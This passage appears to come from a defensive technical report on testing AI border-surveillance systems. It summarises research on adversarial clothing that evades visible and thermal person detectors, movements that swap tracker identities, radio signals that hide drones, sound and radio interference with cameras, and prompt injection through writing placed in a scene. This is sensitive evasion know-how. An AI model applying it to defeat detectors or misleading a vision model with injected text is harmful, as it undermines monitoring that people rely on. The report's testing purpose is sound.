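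Before the first walk, the tester has to write down what counts as a detection. A reasonable rule is to count an alarm if it classifies the target as a person, comes while the walker is still in the tower's area, and gives a position close enough for a patrol to find them. Under that rule, a group of walkers that the software classifies as cattle is a miss. Such misses should have their own column in the results because the remedy is better labels or more training footage of groups, whereas a walker who never appeared on camera suggests a problem with the radar cue or the tower's location.

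For the same reason, the results should show how far each crossing got through the system. In a hypothetical test of 100 crossings, the radar cues the camera 90 times, the walker appears in the camera's picture 80 times, the detector recognises a person 70 times, and agents receive an alarm 65 times. The whole system misses 35% of walkers, but the detector accounts for only 10 of the 35 misses. A patch aimed at the camera can add misses only among the 65 crossings that would otherwise have raised an alarm. Without this breakdown, a tester could attribute the radar's misses to the patch.

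An overall miss rate also depends heavily on which crossings the tester chose. A contractor who schedules most walks on clear nights, half a mile from the tower, will get an excellent result. The agency should therefore see separate results for at least these conditions:

| Condition | What to record | Why it changes detection |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Range to the tower, and the walker's height in pixels | A distant person gives the detector less detail |
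| Weather | Rain, fog, dust, wind, and air and ground temperature | A thermal camera has little contrast when the ground is as warm as a person |
| Terrain | Sight line, slope and vegetation | Hills and brush hide all or part of the body |
| Time of day | Light level and the sun's direction | Glare, shadows and the switch between day and night cameras |
| Group size | Number of people and the spacing between them | People overlap in the picture, and agents report groups classed as cattle |

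Routes with no line of sight belong in a separate group, since no detector could succeed there. They still count in measuring the network's coverage, because a smuggler can use them.

The test must measure false alarms over the same period, because a low threshold can make the miss rate look good. A tester can count false alarms per tower per night, with and without livestock nearby. Testing near livestock is worthwhile because a developer under pressure to reduce cattle alarms could easily make the software worse at recognising groups of people.

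### From frames to alarms

Researchers usually report a physical attack's success as the percentage of video frames in which it fooled the detector. But agents respond to alarms, and converting that percentage into alarms is less straightforward than it looks.

The simplest case is Zhang and colleagues' estimate that detecting a moving vehicle takes 3.3 seconds on average. It assumes 30 frames a second and independent errors, so a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. With a 0.01 probability of detection per frame, the average wait is 1/0.01 = 100 frames, or about 3.3 seconds. The researchers consider this enough for "a clever processing algorithm" to follow the vehicle.

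The wait is longer if the tracker needs several detections. Take a hypothetical rule under which the software divides the video into separate blocks of 10 frames and needs at least 3 detections within one block. The probability that a block raises an alarm is

P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 3 to k = 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 10. This comes to about 0.000114, or one block in roughly 8,800. With three blocks a second, the average wait is 49 minutes. A person who crosses the camera's view in one minute has about a 2% chance of setting off the alarm, even though the detector will almost certainly have found them in at least one frame.

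The rule for counting detections matters as much as the detector. If the software required 3 detections within 10 seconds instead of within 10 frames, the average wait would fall to about 17 seconds, but false detections would also have more time to add up.

All of these figures assume that errors are independent, but in real video they usually aren't. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same pose, light and background, so a detector that misses a person in one will probably miss them in the next. The table compares three patterns under the rule of 3 detections in a block of 10. In each, the detector misses 99% of frames overall.

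| Pattern of detections | Wait for a detection | Wait for an alarm | Chance of an alarm in a one-minute crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from frame to frame | 3.3 seconds on average | 49 minutes on average | About 2% |
| Runs of 10 frames in a row, one run every 1,000 frames | Up to 33 seconds | Up to about 33 seconds | 100% |
| One crossing in 100 visible in every frame, the other 99 in none | Immediate, or never | Immediate, or never | 1% |

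Correlation can help either the defender or the attacker. When detections come in short runs, the gaps between runs are longer, but alarms are far more frequent because the detections fall close together. In the last pattern, whatever hides the person in the first frame hides them all the way across, so waiting doesn't help. RAND's 3.3 seconds would then be badly wrong for 99 crossings out of 100. A tester cannot distinguish these cases from the percentage of frames with a detection, and so should keep the frame-by-frame record and also count alarms per crossing.

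A change of label can interrupt a person's track even when the detector finds the person in every frame. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep those positions. A border tracker that discards positions in the same way might start a new track whenever a group's label switched from "person" to "cow". Testers can look for this by logging the label and track number for each frame.

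### How many crossings are enough

A small test with no misses is weak evidence that a system has a low miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in n independent crossings is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 crossings, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A system that misses 1% of people would therefore pass such a test less than one time in twenty, so about 300 crossings without a miss are needed to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. More generally, after a test with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of crossings, so 60 crossings without a miss support a claim of "below 5%".

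A single miss raises the number of crossings needed to support the 1% claim to 473 in total. Testers should choose the number in advance, because someone who keeps adding crossings until the result looks good enough will pass bad systems too often.

In this rule, each crossing is one trial, however many frames it produces. Ten one-minute crossings produce 18,000 frames but count as only ten trials, so if all ten lead to an alarm, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Even 300 crossings are too few if the same volunteer walks the same path on one dry night, because the results will be correlated. The crossings have to be spread over different people, routes, nights and towers.

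Testing every combination of conditions to this standard is impractical. Four distances, three kinds of weather, two kinds of terrain, two times of day and three group sizes make 144 combinations, and 300 crossings for each would take 43,200 walks. A more realistic plan starts with a few crossings in many combinations to find the weak ones, since bad performance shows up quickly. If a tower misses 12 of 30 groups in fog, the true miss rate is very probably above 20%, and the agency needs no more walks to know it has a problem. It can save the long runs for the few conditions in which it intends to rely on a very low miss rate.

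To have an 80% chance of recognising that an attack has cut detection from 90% to 80%, at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 200 baseline crossings and another 200 with the altered appearance. Walking both kinds on the same nights and routes, in random order, keeps testers from mistaking a change in the weather for an effect of the attack.

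## Testing cameras against altered appearance

After measuring how often a tower misses ordinary walkers, a tester can change how the walkers look and see whether the tower misses more. Researchers have run small versions of this experiment since 2019, mostly with computer-generated patterns on clothing. Some report success rates close to 100%, but those figures tend to come from simulation, and field trials typically put the wearer within 15 metres of the camera.

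### The average that an attacker minimizes

To compute an evasive pattern, an attacker leaves the detector's parameters fixed and adjusts the pattern, step by step, so that the detector becomes less confident that it sees a person. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, write this goal as an average. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the pattern δ in P that minimizes

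E[ c(t(x ⊕ δ); θ) ], with x drawn from D and t drawn from T.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The pattern |
| P | All patterns that someone could physically make and wear |
| x, D | A picture of a person, and the collection it comes from |
| x ⊕ δ | The same picture with the pattern on the person |
| t, T | A random change in viewpoint, distance, lighting or the hang of the cloth, and the range of such changes |
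| c | The detector's confidence that the person is there, from 0 to 1 |
| θ | The detector's parameters, which stay fixed |
| E | The average over all these pictures and changes |

Because nobody can average over every possible view, Hu, Guo and colleagues take N pictures, apply L random changes to each, and average the N × L scores.

The attacker needs to lower the detector's average score across many views because a person crossing a camera's view turns, bends and changes size, and a pattern computed for one photograph may fail in the next. Suppose a detector reports a person when the score reaches 0.7, and it is tested from ten angles. Pattern A lowers the score to 0.05 from the front but leaves it at 0.9 from the other nine angles, so its average is 0.815. Pattern B lowers the score to 0.5 from every angle. Although A has the lowest single score, B has the lower average and keeps its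 wearer below the threshold from all ten angles, while A does so only from the front.

Researchers optimize the average score, but a pattern with a low average can still fail against a tower. A third pattern that scores 0.1 from nine angles and 0.95 from the tenth averages 0.185, which is much better than B by the attacker's formula. However, it exposes the wearer at the tenth angle, and a tracker that gets enough frames from that angle will raise an alarm.

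### From a cardboard patch to whole garments

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) computed an adversarial patch using full access to YOLOv2, a fast object detector. They optimized the patch to minimize the detector's estimate of the probability that a box in the image contains an object. To keep the patch printable, they penalized colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

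The team then pasted the patch into a public set of pedestrian photographs. YOLOv2 found only 26% of the people it had found without the patch. With a patch of random noise in the same place, it still found 87%, so covering part of the body accounts for 13 points of the loss and the patch's computed pattern accounts for the other 61. The team also filmed people holding a printed patch. The patch seemed to work when held in the right position, but the team didn't measure how often. It worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

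Unlike flat cardboard, a shirt wrinkles as its wearer moves, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, added the folding of cloth to the random changes in T. Their shirt had an attack success rate of 74% against YOLOv2 in digital tests and 57% in physical ones. (The attack success rate is usually the share of images in which the detector misses the person.) The patch designed by Thys and colleagues reached only 18% when Xu and colleagues printed it on a shirt. The detector was the same, so most of the difference probably comes from how well each team anticipated how its design would look on camera.

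Viewing angle was the next obstacle, because a pattern on the chest does little when the wearer turns sideways. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) warned of "catastrophic drops" in success when the angle changes, so they covered whole garments. Later teams simulated a clothed body in three dimensions, which lets them include every side of the person in the average.

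### Visible-light cameras

The whole-garment approach now works well against visible-light cameras at short range. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% from most viewing angles in a full circle around the wearer, in physical trials indoors and outdoors. The success rate of clothing made with an earlier method, AdvCaT, varied widely with the angle. Ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect, so a busy pattern alone didn't confuse the detector.

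*VFACamou* (2026) compares attacks on eight detectors. Its own method succeeded 93% of the time against Faster R-CNN, 66% against YOLOv8 and 56% against YOLOv9, but only 40% against the much older YOLOv3, so a detector's age is a poor guide to its resistance. For the physical trials, the researchers computed patterns using Faster R-CNN, printed them, filmed the wearers outdoors in different poses and at varying distances, and ran the footage through several detectors. They report that the patterns remained effective.

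In the same comparison, four earlier methods, including the one by Thys and colleagues, succeeded against YOLOv9 between 0.1% and 12% of the time. A tester who printed one of those older patterns would have concluded that YOLOv9 was safe, although a newer method defeats it more than half the time. An old pattern can show that a detector is weak, but its failure is little evidence that the detector would resist patterns computed for it.

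### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off instead of the light they reflect. Two colours of ink on one shirt are usually about equally warm, so a printed pattern largely disappears in the thermal picture. The attacker has to change how warm parts of the body appear. This allows much less detail than ink because heat spreads and blurs fine edges, and a thermal picture has one brightness channel instead of three colour channels, often at low resolution. Hu, Guo and colleagues therefore search among coarse, smooth shapes that a few numbers can describe, instead of adjusting thousands of separate pixels.

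The attack is black-box because it uses only the detector's confidence scores, though a tower doesn't expose even those to outsiders. In digital tests on nine detectors, average success ranged from 53% to 78% across five collections of thermal images. On the main collection, success was 90% against Faster R-CNN but 20% against DETR, a transformer-based detector. The field trial tested only YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. Success was 100% up to 6 metres and fell to 85% at 8.4 metres.

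The overall field result of 93% is higher than the 62% that the same method achieved digitally against YOLOv3 on the main collection, although attacks normally weaken in physical use. The field result is probably higher because the field pictures showed people close up in a narrower range of scenes, so 93% shouldn't be taken as the attack's general strength.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test of recent detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*. They trained YOLOv9 further on thermal street scenes, then attacked it with full knowledge of the model. Eight volunteers in three kinds of clothing turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. The detector missed people wearing clothing computed for the attack in 80% of indoor images and 77% of outdoor ones, compared with 7% and 8% for people in ordinary clothing.

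The third kind of clothing carried the same materials in random positions, and the detector missed people wearing it in 27% of indoor images and 23% of outdoor ones. Someone who knew nothing about the detector could therefore have roughly tripled its miss rate. Computing the positions instead of choosing them at random raised the miss rate by more than 50 additional percentage points.

Fog and hours of wear had little effect on the attack. It succeeded 78% of the time in sunshine and 75% in fog, and its success rate fell from 83% to 78% over five hours of wear. Posture mattered more, and success was about 20 percentage points lower when wearers crossed their arms and covered part of the pattern. Success also dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. Zhu, Huang and colleagues suggest that hot weather weakens the attack too, because the pattern needs a temperature difference to show up.

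Knowing the model also mattered. In physical tests, a pattern computed only on YOLOv9 succeeded 42% of the time against YOLOv11, a 2024 model, and 19% against DINO, another transformer design. A pattern computed on three detectors at once succeeded 63% of the time against YOLOv11 and 57% against DINO, neither of which was among the three. Keeping a tower's model secret would therefore make such clothing less effective but not harmless, much as RAND found with its small image classifier.

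### Visible and thermal cameras together

Many installations pair visible and thermal cameras, and a person who evades one may stand out in the other. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) computed a clothing design to evade both. They attacked three detectors that merge the visible and thermal images at different stages, plus separate visible and thermal versions of YOLOv11, again with full knowledge of the models.

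The attack's success rate averaged 99.6% in digital tests and 71% in field tests, which involved five volunteers, indoor and outdoor scenes, and times of day from morning to nightfall. In the field, the attack succeeded least often against the two YOLOv11 detectors, at 61% for visible light and 64% for thermal.

The adversarial clothing accounted for only about 57 points of the 71% miss rate, because the detectors also missed people in ordinary clothing 14% of the time on average in the field. In the digital tests, they had missed almost nobody in ordinary clothing. Random patterns also produced a 14% miss rate, so they had no effect in this trial, unlike in the thermal one.

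Clothing optimized to fool one detector did not always fool another. In digital tests, clothing optimized against the detector that merges the pictures first succeeded 99% of the time against the one that merges them midway, but only 1% of the time against the YOLOv11 pair. Clothing optimized against all the detector designs together succeeded at least 76% of the time on four detector set-ups that the team had not used to create it. A second camera therefore does not guarantee protection against an attacker who has prepared for it, although it makes the attacker's task harder.

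The table compares the three field trials.

| Study | Camera | Detector and attacker's knowledge | People or footage | Distance | Missed with computed pattern | Missed in ordinary clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Guo and colleagues | Thermal | YOLOv3; confidence scores only | 232 images | 4.8–8.4 m | 93% | Left out: the measure counts only people detected without the pattern |
| Zhu, Huang and colleagues | Thermal | YOLOv9; full knowledge | 8 people, 100 videos | 3–7 m | 80% indoors, 77% outdoors | 7% indoors, 8% outdoors |
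| Zhu, Zeng and colleagues | Visible and thermal | Three merging detectors and two YOLOv11 models; full knowledge | 5 people, 116 videos | 2–15 m | 71% on average | 14% on average |

### What the results mean for a tower

All three trials took place much closer to the camera than most border crossings happen. Distance in metres is the wrong measure, though, because a zoom lens can make up for it. A person's height in the picture is approximately

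h = f × H / d,

where h is the height in pixels, f the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels, H the person's real height and d the distance. With f = 1,000, a person 1.7 metres tall at 10 metres is 170 pixels high. A long lens with f = 20,000 gives the same 170 pixels at 200 metres, but only 17 pixels at 2 kilometres. At 17 pixels little of any pattern survives, and the detector has little to recognise a person by either.

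Results can differ even when pixel heights are equal, because haze and shimmering air over 200 metres blur the picture in a way a short-range trial can't reproduce. Testers therefore have to measure the effect outdoors at the real distance.

One experiment tested an attack at tower-like distances, but it altered the video rather than the scene. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf used full knowledge of the YOLOv3 detector to add a faint computed pattern to footage of vehicles 1 to 4.5 kilometres away. A pattern computed only from vehicles at 1.5 kilometres cut the detector's score for finding and naming vehicles at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same strength barely changed the score. Distance therefore doesn't protect a detector from an intruder who can alter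 the camera feed, and preventing such tampering is a job for conventional security. An intruder who can only change their clothes would need a pattern that still works after being captured through the air and the lens.

The same experiment shows why each type of camera needs its own test. A pattern computed for daytime thermal video reduced the detector's score by 97% on that video but by only 29% on visible-light video. A pattern computed for visible light reduced the thermal scores by 7% during the day and 2% at night. The baseline also matters, because the 100% reduction at 4.5 kilometres was from a score of just 0.10.

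Differing confidence thresholds also make published rates harder to compare. Hu, Guo and colleagues counted a person as missed when the detector's confidence fell below 0.5, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues used 0.6, and Zhu, Huang and colleagues used 0.7. The last team also varied the threshold and found that attacks succeeded more often at higher values. An agency that runs its towers at 0.4 should therefore expect fewer misses from the same clothing than a laboratory testing at 0.7.

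These rates also don't translate directly into missed crossings. YOLOv9 missed the wearer in 77% of outdoor thermal images, and the tower in the earlier example needs 3 detections in a block of 10 frames to raise an alarm. If misses were independent, it would have a 96% chance of doing so within two seconds. But if the clothing always hid 77% of wearers and never hid the rest, 77% of crossings would go unreported. The published figure doesn't establish which is closer to a real crossing, because the volunteers were turning in place.

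### Breaking a track without hiding

An attacker can also confuse the tracker without attacking the detector. Hiding from the detector requires a low detection score in nearly every frame. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which an attack on the detector had to succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to affect the tracker. Breaking a track may take only a few frames at the right moment, even if the detector works correctly throughout.

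The weakness lies in how a tracker decides who is who. It compares the boxes it has predicted, usually by assuming steady movement, with the detected ones and chooses the pairing with the lowest total mismatch. Call the two detected people a and b, and their predicted boxes A and B. The tracker swaps their identities if

d(a, B) + d(b, A) < d(a, A) + d(b, B),

where d is the mismatch between a detected and a predicted box, from 0 for a perfect overlap to 1 for none. If the correct pairing has mismatches of 0.6 and 0.5 and the swapped pairing has 0.3 and 0.4, the totals are 1.1 and 0.7, and the tracker gets both people wrong. Someone who moves unexpectedly close to another person can cause this without wearing anything unusual.

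In simulation, Wang and colleagues used full knowledge of a tracker called SORT to compute such movements against it, and the movements worked every time. They also worked against five other trackers in 74% to 93% of simulated pedestrian scenes. People can't follow a computed path that precisely, so in the real trials a walker who knew nothing about the tracker made simple movements instead. A rooftop camera filmed 40 attempts at each of two movements, and further trials used a camera on a car.

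The attack's success rate in the real trials ranged from 0% to 45% and depended heavily on the tracker. Under the rooftop camera, Deep OC-SORT confused two similarly dressed people in 45% of attack attempts, compared with 14% when people simply crossed paths. SORT's error rate rose from 8% to 30%. StrongSORT, the slowest of the six trackers, made no such mistakes under that camera, with or without an attack. Trackers that also compare appearance generally did better when the two people wore different clothes.

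A printed pattern can also disrupt tracking. In *PapMOT*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed patches that make the detector draw an extra box over a person, and the tracker may then follow that box instead. The attack performed strongly in digital tests, but the physical results consist mainly of filmed examples. Plain white, plain black and photographic patches of the same size did not disrupt tracking. The patches worked only at distances of 0.8 to 4.1 metres, and usually only at narrow angles. At that range, the method could matter in a vehicle lane but would hardly matter at a surveillance tower.

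For a border agency, a swapped identity is usually less serious than a missed person, because both people remain on the screen and a patrol sent to a group will find everyone in it. A swap does harm when the agency wants to follow one person, for instance from a crossing point to a waiting car, or when a track passes from one tower to the next. A broken track can also delay an alarm if the software waits for a track to reach a certain length. Testers should therefore count swaps and breaks separately from missed people.

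### Writing in view of a model that describes scenes

An agency may add a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and replies in sentences. It could describe an alert to an operator or search old footage for "a white van with its doors open". Such a model can read, so any writing in the scene becomes part of its input. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with phrases, identified the apple as an iPod.

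Writing in a picture can give a model a false description of the scene. If the model produces sentences, the writing may also change its task. Such models receive their instructions as text, and they may treat words in a picture as instructions too, which security researchers call prompt injection.

The writing has to be legible to work. In the example above, where a person is 170 pixels tall, a letter 10 centimetres high covers 10 pixels, which is barely readable. At 2 kilometres through the same lens, it covers one pixel. Ordinary ink also tends not to show up in thermal images. Visible-light cameras at vehicle lanes and drones that fly close to their subjects are therefore the most exposed.

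The damage that writing in the scene can do depends on the model's job. If the model only captions alarms that the detector has already raised, misleading text may confuse the operator, but the operator still receives the alarm. If the model can dismiss alarms as harmless, the text can cause a miss. A tester can film the same vehicle with no writing, with unrelated writing, with writing that contradicts the scene and with writing worded as an instruction. The unrelated writing serves as a control, since these models may vary their wording for many reasons. The results should show how often the description changed and, separately, how often the system handled the alarm differently.

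### A test for cameras

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026), a survey of this research, concludes that measuring an attack's success per frame in visible light is a useful starting point but no longer enough. It calls for results over time and across sensors, cameras and distances. With a few additions, the agency can get all of these from the staged crossings it used to measure its baseline.

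The first addition is a white-box pattern, computed for the detector and threshold that the towers use. A second pattern, computed on substitute models, shows what an outsider might achieve. A pattern copied from an old paper cannot replace either of them, for the reason that YOLOv9 illustrates.

The second is a set of controls that separates the effect of the computation from everything else about the garment. The figures in this table are invented.

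| What the walker wears | Missed crossings out of 200 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Own clothes, unaltered | 20 | 10% |
| Ordinary garment of the same cut and weight | 24 | 12% |
| Garment with the test materials in random positions | 48 | 24% |
| Garment with the computed pattern | 90 | 45% |

The computed pattern raises the miss rate by 35 points. Of these, 2 come from wearing a bulkier garment, 12 from the materials and 21 from the computation. A tester who ran only the tests in the first and last rows would attribute all 35 points to the computation. The agency would then overlook that an attacker with no technical skill could double the misses compared with an ordinary garment.

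The comparison is far more efficient if each walker wears all four outfits on the same route and night, because the tester can then focus on the rounds in which the outfits gave different results. Suppose that in 12 of 40 rounds the tower missed the walker in the computed pattern but detected the same walker in the ordinary garment, and that in two rounds the reverse happened. If the pattern had no effect, each of those 14 rounds would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of the tower missing only the pattern in 12 or more of them would be about 0.6%. Forty rounds can therefore reveal a large effect, but measuring its size accurately takes many more.

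Testers should begin at close range, where an attack is most likely to work, and record the walker's height in pixels as well as the distance. If the white-box pattern causes no extra misses when the walker fills much of the picture, testers can postpone long-range trials. If it does, the walker should move farther from the camera in stages until the effect disappears. Testers should run a separate series for every type of visible and thermal camera in the network, at the zoom settings operators use and on both warm and cool nights.

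Several cameras can film the same walk at once. The tester should save the video exactly as the detector receives it, then replay it through other software versions, thresholds and trackers. Replaying takes little extra work and gives a fair comparison because every version processes the same walks. It doesn't enlarge the sample, however, so 200 walks replayed through five versions still count as 200 walks.

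The main result is again whether agents got a usable alarm for each crossing. The tester should also record how far the walker got before the first alarm and how many separate tracks the software created for one person. Some walks need two people whose paths cross, because a test with one walker can't reveal an identity swap.

Showing the recordings to an agent who doesn't know which outfit is which also helps determine whether someone watching live video would notice the garment.

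A garment that works against a deployed detector is an evasion tool, and so is the file used to make it. The agency should number the test garments, lock them up between trials and destroy them afterwards. Tower operators need the miss rates and the conditions in which they occurred, which the test report can include without reproducing the garment's pattern.

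## Testing radar, ground sensors and position signals

An attack on the radar or ground sensor that tells a tower's camera where to look can make the system miss a target before any image model runs. These sensors, and the position signals that ships and drones depend on, can fail under attack in three ways. The signal may carry false information, which working equipment receives correctly. Interference may disturb the sensor's electronics and make it record something that was never there. Or the sensor may measure correctly, but the classifier, the model that identifies the source of the signal, gives a wrong answer.

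All three can look the same on an operator's screen, but they need different fixes. Retraining a classifier, for instance, does not correct a false position broadcast by a tanker.

| Failure | Example | How a tester finds it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information in the signal | A ship reports a position hundreds of miles from where it is | Compare the report with a measurement that doesn't depend on it | Authenticated signals, or a permanent independent check |
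| Interference with the electronics | Vibration or radio noise distorts a picture | Compare the raw output with that of an undisturbed sensor of the same type | Shielding, filtering or a better mount |
| Misled classifier | A drone's signal is in the recording, but the software reports no drone | Replay the recording and have a specialist examine it | Retraining, or a different classifier |

Two of these tests need the sensor's raw output. If a system stores only its alerts, nobody can tell afterwards whether the electronics or the classifier failed.

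### Radar and radio detection of drones

A radar measures distance from the time an echo takes to return, and speed from the change in the echo's frequency. For a target approaching at speed v, the change is

f = 2v / λ,

where λ is the radar's wavelength. With a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second changes the frequency by 100 hertz. The person's arms and legs move faster and slower than the torso, which spreads the echo around that value. A drone's rotors spread it much more widely. Engineers call this spread the micro-Doppler signature, and a classifier uses it to tell people, vehicles and drones apart. Without the classifier, the radar reports only that something is moving at walking pace, which could be a cow.

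*The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals* (2025) describes an attack that smears this signature and drastically reduces a classifier's accuracy. The attacker has to alter the transmitted signal before it reaches the person, and the target is a system that listens to reflections of other people's wireless transmissions. An outsider can't do this to a tower that sends out its own radar signal. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) concerns cognitive radars, which adjust their transmissions to what they observe, and cites earlier attacks on synthetic aperture radar, the imaging type that RAND tested in software. Public miss rates under attack are hard to find for the small ground radars that watch for walkers, so an agency will probably have to measure its own by recording the radar's label for every walker, vehicle and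 animal in the staged crossings.

The evidence is better for passive radio detectors, which pick up the signals a drone exchanges with its pilot. The software turns these signals into a spectrogram, a picture of how their frequencies change over time, and an object detector draws boxes on it as it would on a photograph. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, computed a second radio signal that hides one type of drone while leaving others detectable.

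The team first added the signal to recordings. When the team had full knowledge of the detector, the signal lowered the score for finding the chosen drone from at least 0.90 to 0.08 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against a detector design that the team had not used to compute the signal, the score fell only to between 0.33 and 0.64. Random noise had almost no effect.

The team then transmitted the attack signal in an office, with the drone 3, 5 or 7 metres from the antenna. Without the attack, five detectors had missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of the drone's signals. During the attack, they missed at least 99% in 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance, and between 71.5% and 91% in the other four. They still found most signals from the other drones.

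The antenna recorded both transmissions accurately, so the attack seems to have misled the classifier rather than jammed the receiver. But the trial doesn't quite prove this, because Gazit and colleagues report the random-noise control only for the recordings. The drones were also switched on but not flying, and the attacker had computed the signal on substitutes for all five detector designs. A border agency repeating the trial should fly the drone at realistic distances and include the noise control. It should use a shielded room or get permission to transmit, since the test could interfere with other radio users.

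### Seismic, acoustic and fibre-optic sensors

A seismic sensor measures ground movement, and an acoustic sensor measures changes in air pressure. Fibre-optic sensing turns a buried or fence-mounted cable into a long row of such sensors. An instrument sends light pulses down the cable, and a little light scatters back from every point. Nearby sound or vibration changes the returning light, and the time that light takes to return shows where along the cable the disturbance happened.

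According to *Machine Learning For Distributed Acoustic Sensors* (2019), an instrument sending about 1,000 pulses a second can cover up to 40 kilometres of cable at 10-metre intervals, or about 4,000 listening points. It can register frequencies up to 500 hertz, half the pulse rate. The underlying technique is also a standard way to check telecommunications cables, so a cut cable is one of the easier faults to find.

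AI lets a fibre sensor tell one kind of disturbance from another. At least one earlier system treated any change in the signal as an intrusion, which is of little use beside a road. *SagnacAssisted Enhanced OTDR for Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (2026) tests classifiers on a 10-kilometre fibre, with people climbing, knocking on and cutting a fence, and with manual and mechanical digging in sandy soil. It trains on 80% of the samples and tests on the other 20%. An auditor reviewing such results should ask whether samples from the same digging session are in both sets, because the classifier might then recognise the session rather than the digging. The auditor also needs results from the agency's own soil, since digging in wet clay, for example, may produce quite different vibrations.

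These experiments measure ordinary errors. For a deliberate attack, the closest published comparison seems to be a simulation from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin's *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024). In it, a submarine tries to pass an underwater microphone while a separate loudspeaker plays a computed sound f. The attacker chooses f to maximize

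L(Φ(ŝ), y),

where ŝ is the spectrogram of everything that reaches the microphone, Φ the classifier, y the correct answer and L the loss. The attacker can't edit ŝ directly. Both the submarine's noise and the loudspeaker's have to travel through the water first, so the researchers made the physics of sound waves a condition of the calculation. They found sounds that misled several kinds of model while barely changing the spectrogram.

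The simulated water was open, with no echoes from the seabed or surface. Soil has layers, stones and moisture that changes with the weather, which make it harder to predict what will reach a sensor. That probably makes a computed attack on a ground sensor more difficult, but nobody seems to have published a test of one on fibre-optic sensing. The same caution applies to seismic classifiers. An agency can start with a cruder test by measuring how many more walkers the system misses while a vehicle is running nearby.

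It may be unclear what a tunnel sensor has to achieve. GAO lists CBP's Cross Border Tunnel Threat programme among those with lifetime costs of at least $1 billion. As of September 2025, the programme hadn't reached the stage at which DHS must approve its cost, schedule and performance goals, so testers had no approved goals to measure against.

### Sound and radio interference with cameras

In the clothing and patch experiments, the camera accurately recorded a misleading scene, but an attacker can also disturb the camera itself. *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, June 2026), a study done largely at Los Alamos National Laboratory, used sound to vibrate a commercial webcam and ran its video through the object detector YOLO11. Earlier research had used ultrasound against the sensors that stabilize a camera's picture and succeeded nearly 100% of the time, but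 only at short range. The new study tried lower tones, which can travel farther, on a camera without stabilization.

The researchers fixed the webcam rigidly to a loudspeaker and pointed it at a monitor that showed, one at a time, 100 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. For each photograph, they recorded three-second clips with different tones and a control clip without sound. At the most disruptive tones, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and average confidence by more than 7%. Most other tones had little effect. The detector missed some objects, mislabelled others and found a few that weren't there, including a "person" in a stretch of road.

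These results show that vibration can disturb a detector without anyone touching its software. The vibration passed straight from the speaker into the camera through a solid mount, so the results don't establish that a loudspeaker could do this from across a field. The study tested only one webcam and no real outdoor scene. Its description of the attack as stealthy and "hardware-agnostic" goes well beyond this evidence.

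Another weakness is how Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues define the detection rate. They use the share of the detector's boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, rather than the share of objects found. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes in silence, 80 of them above 0.5, and only 50 with the sound on, 40 of them above 0.5. The rate is 80% both times, although half the boxes are gone. Detecting a person who isn't there would even raise the rate if the confidence were high. The reported 10% therefore can't be converted into a number of missed people.

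A tower test should count missed crossings while a sensor on the camera mount records vibration. Wind and passing lorries also shake towers, so the tester can compare calm and windy nights before trying deliberate sound. If misses rise with vibration, damping or a stiffer mount is the obvious fix. The researchers write that conventional defences such as adversarial training are ineffective against the acoustic attack, but they didn't test any.

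Radio energy can also disturb a camera. An image sensor turns light into small voltages, then into numbers. Interference that enters before the voltages are converted changes the picture, and a later digital integrity check will accept the altered picture as genuine. Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, measured how this makes object detectors give wrong results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced rainbow-like colours that survived the camera's image processing and caused significant errors.

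*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) states that no effective defence exists, though this claim also helps justify the detection method it proposes. It also warns that the effect varies with the camera, its configuration and the attack. A laboratory result on one sensor model therefore doesn't show whether another is vulnerable, so each camera type on the network needs its own test.

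### Satellite positioning

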